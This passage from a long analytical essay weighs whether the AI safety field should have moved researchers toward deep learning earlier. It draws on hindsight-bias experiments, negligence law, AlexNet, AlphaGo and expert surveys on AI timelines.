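Outcomes also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students on a course in decision-making imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with a red card winning $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the evenly split deck. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is poor, and less sensible after a red one. But when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less, even though switching was the better decision in that case.

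Baron and Hershey's first experiment was very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. In the replication, different people judged the successes and the failures.

### A flood and the price of preventing it

The experiment closest to the dispute about the safety field concerns an organisation that did not pay for a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to decide whether a city should employ an operator to watch a new drawbridge through the winter. The operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice and debris piled up under it. Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood. The other 51 heard it as a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire an operator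 and a runaway barge had blocked the river and flooded a bakery.

Both groups heard the same six witnesses. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but it had never reached the height of the new bridge. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in forty years. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage.

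The students had to apply a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this rule, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. The city should therefore hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The rule has the same form as the earlier test for moving a researcher from agent foundations to deep learning safety, in which *p* × *b* had to exceed *a*.

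Of the students who judged the decision before the flood, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. Of those who judged it afterward, 57 percent held the city responsible for not hiring one, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew at the time. Most of the second group therefore found negligence in a decision that three quarters of the first group would have made.

The students could find against the city without thinking the flood had been nearly certain. Those who found against it put the yearly chance at 18 percent on average, and those who cleared it put the chance at 7 percent. Before the flood, the corresponding averages were 16 and 7 percent. Knowing about the flood mostly changed whether people put the chance above or below 10 percent. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to match.

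With so few students, the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 55 percentage points. People are also more likely to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting, which may have added to the effect. And the students who judged before the flood were not necessarily right. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet, and in the Nixon study, events that people had thought extremely unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied. So although the experiment shows that the two groups would disagree, critics of the safety field can still argue that people were too complacent beforehand.

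The students also had an easier job than anyone judging the safety field. Both sides agreed on the cost of the operator and the damage from a flood, so the students only had to estimate the probability of a flood. In the AI case, people disagree about all three quantities. Hindsight mainly inflates estimates of *p*, because deep learning has since succeeded. It helps much less with *b*, because people still argue about whether early safety work on neural networks would have done any good.

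### How a small bias can change a verdict

Two meta-analyses have pooled studies of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. These results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. A *d* of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who do not.

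People usually blame someone for a decision only if their estimate of how likely the bad outcome was exceeds some threshold, so hindsight's effect on blame depends on how close their estimates already were to it. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve, and the average estimate without hindsight is 0.2 standard deviations below the threshold for negligence. About 42 percent of people would then find the decision negligent. If hindsight raises everyone's estimate by 0.39 standard deviations, the share rises to about 58 percent, a majority. If the average estimate starts two standard deviations below the threshold, the same bias raises the share only from about 2 to 5 percent.

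Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated from their data that hindsight might change no one's decision or at most the decisions of 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Hindsight therefore matters most when the decision was close. It has little bearing on the claim that the safety field should have read the main papers on neural networks, but it could much more easily distort a claim that the field should have moved a third of its people to deep learning by a particular year.

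Neither average applies directly to the dispute about deep learning. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and this dispute is about a real event. But people in the experiments had usually known the outcome for minutes, while people judging the safety field have known for years that deep learning succeeded.

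### Remedies that work and remedies that do not

People on both sides of this dispute know about hindsight bias. Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment in a LessWrong essay called *Hindsight bias*, and commenters on the forum often accuse one another of it. But knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have no discernible effect. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers also had no success with telling people to try harder, making the task more personal or paying them for unbiased answers.

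Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a warning about hindsight. The judge told half of the students who heard the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56 percent found against the city, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no warning.

In the experiments that reduced the bias, participants had to do more than the students at the trial, who only had to imagine alternatives. They had to state reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or list facts that supported several possible outcomes. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, find a smaller bias than other studies.

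The remedy of imagining other outcomes can also make hindsight bias worse. In 2002 the psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked some people for two ways an event could have turned out differently, and others for ten. Those asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that few real alternatives existed. A critic who wants to judge the safety field fairly should therefore write down only two or three good reasons why deep learning might have failed.

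### How courts judge decisions after the event

Judges regularly face this problem, because people sue over accidents only after they happen. In *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (2000), Rachlinski asked whether the courts have ignored such biases or adapted to them. Two long-standing legal rules reduce the need for judgements in hindsight, whether or not judges adopted them for that reason.

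In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally asked whether the doctor did what competent doctors in that specialty usually did at the time. The jury does not have to estimate how likely the harm was, because the profession settled on its practice before anyone knew how this patient would fare. Applied to the safety field, this rule would compare MIRI with other well-informed researchers of 2012, most of whom did not expect neural networks to lead to general AI.

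Following common practice is a good defence only if the profession itself was reasonably careful. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have brought a weather warning, but few tugs carried one. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Critics of the AI safety field can make the same argument with some force. The field existed because its members thought most AI researchers were not looking far enough ahead, so they cannot easily defend themselves by saying that they looked no further than those researchers did.

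The other rule, the business judgement rule, protects company directors. American courts generally refuse to decide whether a business decision was wise, provided the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Directors have to take risks, and some sensible risks end in large losses. If shareholders could sue over every loss, directors would avoid even sensible risks. Research is similar, because most ambitious projects fail. A court that treated MIRI like a board of directors would ask whether the institute had looked seriously at the alternatives, including neural networks, and kept looking as the evidence changed, rather than whether agent foundations had been a good bet.

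The two rules can lead to different judgements. An institute that followed a common opinion without examining it might pass the test of custom but fail the test for directors. The test for directors suits the safety field better, because in 2012 the field was too small and new to have a settled custom. However, applying this test requires records of how people reached their decisions.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

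Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people are often right to think better of a prediction once they learn that it came true. They rarely know everything that people knew at the time, and since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the outcome is a clue to which way the missing evidence pointed. Even people who have all the evidence can be unsure how strongly it supported the prediction, so the outcome can help correct their reading of it.

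The flood example shows how much a juror might fairly revise a judgement after learning the outcome. Suppose a juror thinks there is a two-in-three chance that a careful reader of the city's evidence would have put the risk at 4 percent, and a one-in-three chance that the right figure was 16 percent. The average is 8 percent, so the city does not seem liable. Then the juror learns of the flood, which was four times as likely if the higher figure was right. The odds are now two to one in favour of 16 percent, and the average rises to 12 percent. The juror now finds against the city, without having made a mistake in reasoning.

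Some of what psychologists call bias may therefore be sound inference. Three quarters of the endings in Fischhoff's experiments were false, so a student who believed a false ending and reasoned as Hedden recommends would also have given the wrong answer. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) similarly complains that legal writing on the subject has not properly separated the bias from the rational use of outcomes to judge what other people believed.

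Hedden accepts that people can give outcomes too much weight, and his defence does not cover the roulette wheel, where everyone knows the odds and the result gives no further information about the decision. Baron and Hershey take a similar view, since they consider outcomes useful when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. A bad result should then lower the judge's opinion of the reasoning somewhat, but by less as the judge learns more about what the decision maker knew and how they weighed it.

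The success of deep learning is some evidence that the signs in 2012 were stronger than most people thought, and that those who dismissed them reasoned badly. But it is much better evidence about deep learning itself. Researchers learned how far the method goes by building systems that nobody had in 2012, and the papers of the time did not contain that knowledge. Roese and Vohs make a related distinction between learning and blaming. The safety field should use what it now knows to plan its next decade, but it should be more cautious about using that knowledge to judge its past decisions.

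### Five checks for this dispute

These findings suggest some rules for judging the safety field's record in 2012, 2016 and 2019, although they can't make anyone forget the outcome.

1. Use only dated documents. Recollections drift towards what later happened, as the mistaken story about Yudkowsky and symbolic AI showed. The documents also need to be a fair sample of their time, because a reader who knows the ending will pick out the few that seem prophetic. For each paper that pointed to neural networks, it helps to look at what else researchers were excited about that year.

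2. Ask what share of informed people drew the conclusion at the time. If half of the researchers who knew the evidence expected deep learning to lead to general AI, missing it was a serious lapse. If one in fifty did, it was at least not obvious. The judge should decide who counts as informed before counting, since it is tempting to define the informed as those who turned out to be right. And a low count is only a partial defence for people who claimed to see further than their profession.

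3. Argue for the outcome that did not happen. This means writing down two or three specific reasons, drawn from the evidence of the time, why deep learning might have stalled. If the reasons are good, a forecaster who gave the method a modest chance was not being foolish. If even a determined advocate can find only weak ones, the critics have a stronger case.

4. Apply the same rule to rival methods that looked promising. A critic may say that two people should have moved to deep learning as soon as it produced a striking result. If four other methods had produced equally striking results, the same rule would have moved ten people in a field of 20, and eight of them would have gone to methods that did not win. The rule may still be a good one, but that is its real price.

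5. Judge the policy and not the single result. If the yearly chance of a flood was 5 percent, a city that employed the operator for 20 years would spend $2,000,000 to prevent about $1,000,000 of damage, and a flood in the first winter would not make that a good bargain. A policy for the safety field, such as keeping a few people at work on every leading method, likewise has to earn its cost across all the ways in which AI might have developed. The same standard applies to people who backed deep learning early, some of whom may have been right for poor reasons.

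## 2012: the first large success of deep networks

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs labelled by hand. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In autumn 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won using deep neural networks, with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent. The runner-up used hand-designed image features and had an error of 26.2 percent.

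### How AlexNet worked

People now call the winning design AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, the graduate student who built it. It has 60 million weights and 650,000 units (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their original paper). Five of its layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and use the same weights at every position. A filter that picks out vertical edges in one corner therefore picks them out everywhere, so the network needs far fewer examples than if it had to learn about each corner separately. Three further layers combine what the filters detect into a score for each label.

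Little of this was new except the scale. Yann LeCun had worked on convolutional networks in the 1980s, and the training method was just as old. The team had 1.2 million labelled photographs, to which they added shifted and mirrored copies, and they trained the network for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

AlexNet made about 42 percent fewer errors than the runner-up. The previous year's best error was 25.8 percent, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016), so without the Toronto team the contest would have shown no progress in 2012. Anyone following the contest could have noticed this at the time, but could not have known that the best error would fall to 11.2 percent in 2013 and 3.6 percent in 2015. 2012 looks like the start of a trend because of those later figures.

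A reader in 2012 could reasonably have seen AlexNet as a result about vision. The network chose from a fixed list of labels, and it needed more than a thousand labelled examples of each. It did not plan, use language or retain information from one photograph to the next. Even its use of convolution relied on a fact about pictures, that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A researcher could accept the result completely and still expect general AI to need several other parts that nobody had invented.

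### Front-page news and an early sceptic

The better argument for a broader reading was that deep learning was also doing well at several unrelated tasks. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) described these results on the front page of The New York Times that November. Microsoft's speech recognition now got one word in seven or eight wrong, down from one in four or five. In 2011, a Swiss program had identified German traffic signs more accurately than the best of 32 people. Hinton's students had also won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to predict which molecules would make effective drugs. They had entered at the last minute, knew nothing specific about how the molecules bind, and had a fairly small dataset, which neural networks usually handle badly.

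Markoff, a well-informed journalist, wrote a few weeks after AlexNet's victory but did not mention it. He picked other examples, although people now treat that victory as the turning point of the year.

He reminded readers of AI's earlier disappointments but ended with Hinton, who said that the approach "scales beautifully" and would keep improving as long as people made it bigger and faster. This is close to what people later called the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks, more data and more computing power are enough, or nearly enough, to reach general AI. Hinton's claim was weaker, because a method can keep improving without reaching general AI.

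Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published his doubts in The New Yorker within days of Markoff's article. Five years later, he set out his case at greater length in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), where he wrote that the method might be approaching a wall, as he had anticipated in 2012. Some of his evidence was too recent to count in a judgement about 2012. In one 2017 experiment, for example, the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models fell from 75 to 36 percent when researchers added a misleading sentence to the passages they were tested on.

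Other parts of Marcus's case were already old when AlexNet won. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn questioned whether neural networks could handle the kind of structure found in language, where one clause sits inside another. In 2001 Marcus predicted that the networks of the time would have trouble extending such structure to unfamiliar sentences. He had also helped to show, in 1999, that seven-month-old infants can pick up an abstract, language-like rule from two minutes of examples. By comparison, learning from 1.2 million labelled photographs looked very inefficient. Marcus was also right that ImageNet is a "very finite world".

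A forecaster in 2012 had at least two good reasons to think deep learning might stall. Labelled data was expensive, and nobody had shown that networks could handle the structure of language. Researchers later overcame both obstacles by training very large networks on ordinary text, which needs no labels. But in Markoff's article, only the Merck result was much evidence against either reason, and it concerned only the need for data.

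### What two bloggers made of Google's cat detector

Some of the best evidence about scale came out a few months before the ImageNet contest. In June 2012 Google announced a network with more than a billion connections, when most networks had between one and ten million. Its researchers suspected that much larger networks would be significantly more accurate. They used 16,000 processor cores to train the network on unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. According to Markoff, the system then named objects from 20,000 categories with 15.8 percent accuracy, which was low but 70 percent better than the previous best.

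*google brain* (2012), a post of 29 June on a blog about computational intelligence, was unimpressed by the cats. Its writer pointed out that the network "still doesn't know what a cat is" and had no concept of what the images represented. The writer still thought the method had potential, because neural networks had at last reached the age of big data. (The post also credited the network with a billion neurons, when Google had counted connections.)

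*Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a machine learning blog post that discusses the same work as new, went further. The blogger had been cautiously optimistic since seeing a talk by Hinton in 2007, probably the one that a reader later cited against Branwen. Google had now made the networks orders of magnitude larger, and performance had improved to match, so the blogger's confidence had gone up "several notches". But the blogger thought that even with a data centre from 2050, researchers would still have a lot of work to do on algorithms, and that training a network still owed much to "black magic".

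Both reactions hold up well. The second blogger used public information to identify the feature of deep learning that turned out to matter most. But two posts by people interested enough in neural networks to write about them can't be used to estimate what share of informed people thought the same. Neither blogger made a forecast about general AI in these passages.

### A poll taken just after AlexNet

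A poll by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller comes closer to answering that question. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they wrote to four groups to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person or better (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

| Group | Asked in | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
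|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 |
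| All groups | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

Across all groups, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. These medians lean towards the optimists, because 72 of the 170 replies came from conferences for people who wanted to build general AI or worried about it. Some sceptics also refused to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s. He told the organisers, Müller and Bostrom, that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether the majority who had not replied thought differently.

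Respondents to the poll also chose which research approaches they thought might contribute most to such a machine. They could tick any number of the 17 options and ticked nearly five on average.

| Option | Share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, reasoning and other faculties in one system) | 42.0% |
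| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large sets of data | 35.5% |
| Systems that have a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks came fourth in the survey, about 14 people behind cognitive science. Nearly twice as many respondents chose them as chose logic-based systems, the family of methods closest to MIRI's mathematics. Almost a third thought a method that nobody knew yet might be among the most important. So by mid-2013 a well-read outsider should have taken neural networks seriously, but had no reason to think that experts had settled on them.

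The 39.6 percent figure is the share of respondents who ticked neural networks, not the probability that experts gave to deep learning. Someone who ticked that box might have expected neural networks to handle only vision in a machine that reasoned in some other way. The options also overlap, since an algorithm from neuroscience could well be a neural network. A believer in the scaling hypothesis would presumably have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets together, but the published totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to 35.5 percent of respondents having done so. A single poll also cannot show whether AlexNet had changed anyone's mind.

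### Forecasts of when, but not of how

The safety field took forecasting seriously in these years, but its members mostly wrote about dates. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, collected by Singularity Institute staff. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, whatever year they were made. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later reported that the predictions showed "no pattern of convergence".

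The 2012 paper became better known for its finding that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, but this finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "is this person an expert?" apparently recorded how each prediction had been made, so some people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54 percent of those by general AI specialists fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. The lack of convergence does not depend on the misread column. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, people writing before and after 2000 still expected to wait about equally long.

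Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished forecasts that assume AI will come from "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, from those that assume it needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind but very bad at predicting insight. They therefore advised readers to accept a grind forecast only if it came with a good argument that no new insight was necessary. Hinton's remark about making networks bigger and faster was a claim about grind. In 2012 nobody had a good argument that grind alone would lead to general AI, and even the enthusiastic blogger expected to need better algorithms.

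Past AI forecasts were another reason for caution. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, expected rapid progress and were badly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider, was much closer to the truth. Yet Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed more reliable at the time. Someone who knew this history might well have discounted Hinton's claims about his own method.

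The writers closest to MIRI concluded that nobody could say much about when AI would arrive. Muehlhauser (2013), then MIRI's executive director, argued in *When will AI be created?* that people could not be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Yudkowsky's median date for an intelligence explosion was then around 2035, while that of Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, was around 2080, and neither claimed to know the decade.

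This uncertainty was sensible, but it was a weaker reason not to study existing methods than it may have seemed. A forecast that allows for AI in 2100 also allows for it in 2025, and if it came that early, its builders would probably have to use methods that already existed. In a 2016 study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser explained that he cared mainly about what machines would be able to do, and that this was probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind it. That approach is reasonable for planning a budget but less helpful to a researcher deciding whether to learn about neural networks.

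### Enough evidence for one or two people

The evidence of 2012 and 2013 clearly justified watching deep learning, and it probably justified a small team. The team's size can be roughly estimated by dividing the field's effort in proportion to the ticks each approach received in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Neural networks would get about 9 percent, or just under two people in a field of 20. Someone who believed in scaling could add the ticks for hardware and datasets, raising the share to about a quarter, but faster computers and more data would have helped most of the rival methods too.

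The same rule has to apply to other impressive results. In 2011 IBM's Watson, a program that combined many techniques for analysing language, beat the champion Ken Jennings at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. According to a remark quoted in *Will AGI surprise the world?*, Yudkowsky thought the public would be unable to tell later breakthroughs from Watson's victory. A safety researcher who followed machine learning could have told them apart, because IBM had built Watson for a quiz, while people were using much the same deep learning method for photographs, speech and molecules within a single year. If the field had moved people only when a method succeeded in several unrelated areas, it would have moved some to deep learning in 2012 and probably none to Watson's techniques.

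Someone who gave deep learning a 15 percent chance of leading to general AI should have moved one person to neural networks if, should deep learning succeed in this way, a year of that person's work would do about seven times as much good as a year of agent foundations. That is plausible for the first person in an empty area, who would also have been learning skills the field later needed badly, but much harder to believe of the sixth. There was also something to work on. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and several colleagues reported that altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a network like AlexNet mislabel it. The discovery, made with the networks of the day, started a line of research on reliability that safety researchers later joined.

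Judging by its published plans, MIRI had no one working full time on neural networks. In November 2012, the month of Markoff's article, it held a workshop that led to a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Christiano was still developing that theory eleven months later, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), and Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in the design of safe AI. The field did better at monitoring AI progress, since it had paid for a database of forecasts and Bostrom had helped run the poll. But monitoring also requires deciding in advance which results would change the plan, and MIRI seems to have published no list of such results.

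The field therefore fell short by only one or two people in 2012 and 2013. Hiring them might have been difficult, because technology companies were already competing for the few experts in deep learning. In March 2013, Google bought the small company that Hinton had founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. A safety institute funded by donations could not have matched the salaries these companies offered, though it could have paid a graduate student to learn the subject.

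## 2016: AlphaGo and the first machine-learning safety agendas

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one, according to Science News' *Year in review* (2016). By then researchers had applied deep learning to translation, image captions and video games as well as to photographs and speech. Anyone in the safety field who had been waiting since 2012 for more evidence now had a good deal of it, and several people acted on it that year.

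### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, ways to play, which is too many to search completely. Chess has fewer, but still too many, so chess programs search some way ahead and then score the position with a formula. Nobody had found a good formula for Go.

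In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used trained networks in place of the formula. They first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions to predict a strong human player's next move. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to make the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.

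They then trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. Their first attempt, which used complete human games, failed because the network memorised the results. They fixed this by having the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and training on only one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a search through possible continuations. At each step the search followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × *P*/(1 + *N*), where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the first network gives it, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1, a move with a *P* of 0.4 starts with a bonus of 0.4 on top of its *Q*. After three tries the bonus falls to 0.1, the same as for an untried move with a *P* of 0.1, so the search begins to try less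 obvious moves. The search scored each new position by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of one quick, rough game played to the end. AlphaGo then played the move the search had tried most often.

*P* came from the network that imitated people, even though the improved copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues thought the imitating network worked better for this purpose because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

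Without search, the improved copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full system, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015.

### What Go added to photographs

AlphaGo processed the board with the same kind of convolutional layers that AlexNet used to label photographs, but it chose actions whose consequences might not appear for a hundred moves. A network had now learned to judge Go positions, a skill that players often describe as intuition.

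The result also weakened one reason for expecting deep learning to stall. Labelled data had looked like a bottleneck in 2012, but AlphaGo produced most of its own data by playing against itself. However, self-play needs a task that a computer can simulate exactly and that has a clear winner, and most human work does not meet those conditions.

AlphaGo's victory also depended on a search algorithm. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, and considered it a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A reader in 2016 could therefore have taken the victory as support for systems that combine learned and designed parts. Such a design would have suited MIRI, which wanted AI with an explicit goal that people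 could inspect. AlphaGo's goal of winning and its search procedure were explicit, but nobody could interpret the learned evaluations that guided the search.

### Whether AlphaGo came early

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had expected a computer victory over a professional to be at least a decade away. This fairly described expert opinion. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would win without a handicap in about ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions.

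Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was less surprised. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) summarises his argument that AlphaGo was roughly what one should have expected, given how much more hardware, data and effort DeepMind had used. One version, spread across many machines, ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while small teams with modest computers had built earlier Go programs. The hardware used during play can't fully explain AlphaGo's strength, because the version that won 494 of 495 games used only 48 processors and eight graphics chips. But Brundage's argument also covers training and staff, and nobody had worked out in advance how fast Go programs would improve if a rich company worked on them.

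Other experts also played down the result. Bostrom called the technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years (*Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse*, 2016, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation). The computer scientist Michael Littman called the victory over Lee a relatively narrow achievement (*Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, 2016).

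On 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue and robotic cars. He had already named a sudden jump at Go by a neural method as a warning sign, though only in private conversation. He also counted it as a sign that a single network design had learned to play many old video games. In his view, these results suggested that human intelligence was not very complicated and that current algorithms had reached some of its foundations, but they did not show that deep learning in particular would lead all the way to human-level intelligence.

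The post shows that Yudkowsky had noticed the progress and took it very seriously. His caution about deep learning was also reasonable, but it may have led him to see the news as more relevant to how much time was left than to what MIRI should study.

If Brundage was right, the safety field had more reason to study neural networks. Technology companies had plenty of money and hardware, and steady progress driven by those resources is easier to extend than a lucky breakthrough.

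### What the networks still lacked

A month after Lee's defeat, four cognitive scientists argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) that deep learning was missing something important. They accepted that recent progress was exceptional, but said that networks mostly recognise patterns, while people build models of cause and effect. Even infants expect objects to be solid and other people to have goals, and this knowledge lets them learn new things from very few examples.

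"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used the Atari game *Frostbite* as its main example. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had trained the same network design separately on each of 49 Atari games, and it had reached human level or better on 29. On *Frostbite*, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester, even though it had played for 924 hours and the tester for two. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester's average score within about 20 minutes.

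Newer versions of the network had already reached 96 percent of the tester's score when the paper came out, so a reader could have taken *Frostbite* as a sign of how quickly such gaps close. The gap in learning speed had closed far less. After two hours of play, one of the improved versions still scored under 3.5 percent of the tester's total, compared with about 1.5 percent for random button-pressing. People can also take on a new goal at once, such as finishing as close as possible to 300 points or losing as quickly as they can, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

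Lake and colleagues made the same complaint about AlphaGo, which had learned from perhaps 100 million games, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life. They doubted that AlphaGo could adapt to a differently shaped board without new programming and training, as a skilled player can.

They also answered the objection that people bring years of experience to a new game while the network starts from nothing. Some researchers hoped that networks would catch up if they first trained on enough data and rich enough tasks, with far more computing power. This is close to the scaling hypothesis. Lake and colleagues thought the hope deserved exploring but were not sure it was realistic. Evolution found the brain's structure by trying an enormous number of designs, whereas training only adjusts the weights inside a design that people have already chosen, so if that design was wrong, even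 unlimited data might not be enough.

Training on huge amounts of text has since given networks much of what the paper said they lacked. In April 2016, though, there was little evidence that it would, and Lake and colleagues could say without controversy that networks were far from human language abilities. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who now thinks the outcome was obvious. There was also a rival method. Lake's earlier program, which represented each handwritten character as a short procedure for drawing it, could learn a new character from one example. A safety field that moved people towards every promising method would have had to consider this one too, although it had succeeded at far fewer tasks than deep learning.

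But the paper gave the safety field little reason to ignore neural networks. Lake and colleagues expected future systems either to combine neural networks with other ingredients or to use new kinds of network with those ingredients built in. A safety researcher who fully agreed with them could still expect general AI to contain large parts that nobody could interpret.

### A survey of machine learning researchers

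*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted between May and June 2016, of people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (about 21 percent) replied. This was a much better sample of the people building the technology than Müller and Bostrom had obtained in 2012 and 2013.

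Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. They asked a smaller group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 percent point for that question was 122 years away.

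These answers are inconsistent. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the simple medians, which show how much the answers depended on the wording.

| What respondents estimated | For machines that can do every task | For machines that can do every occupation |
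|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

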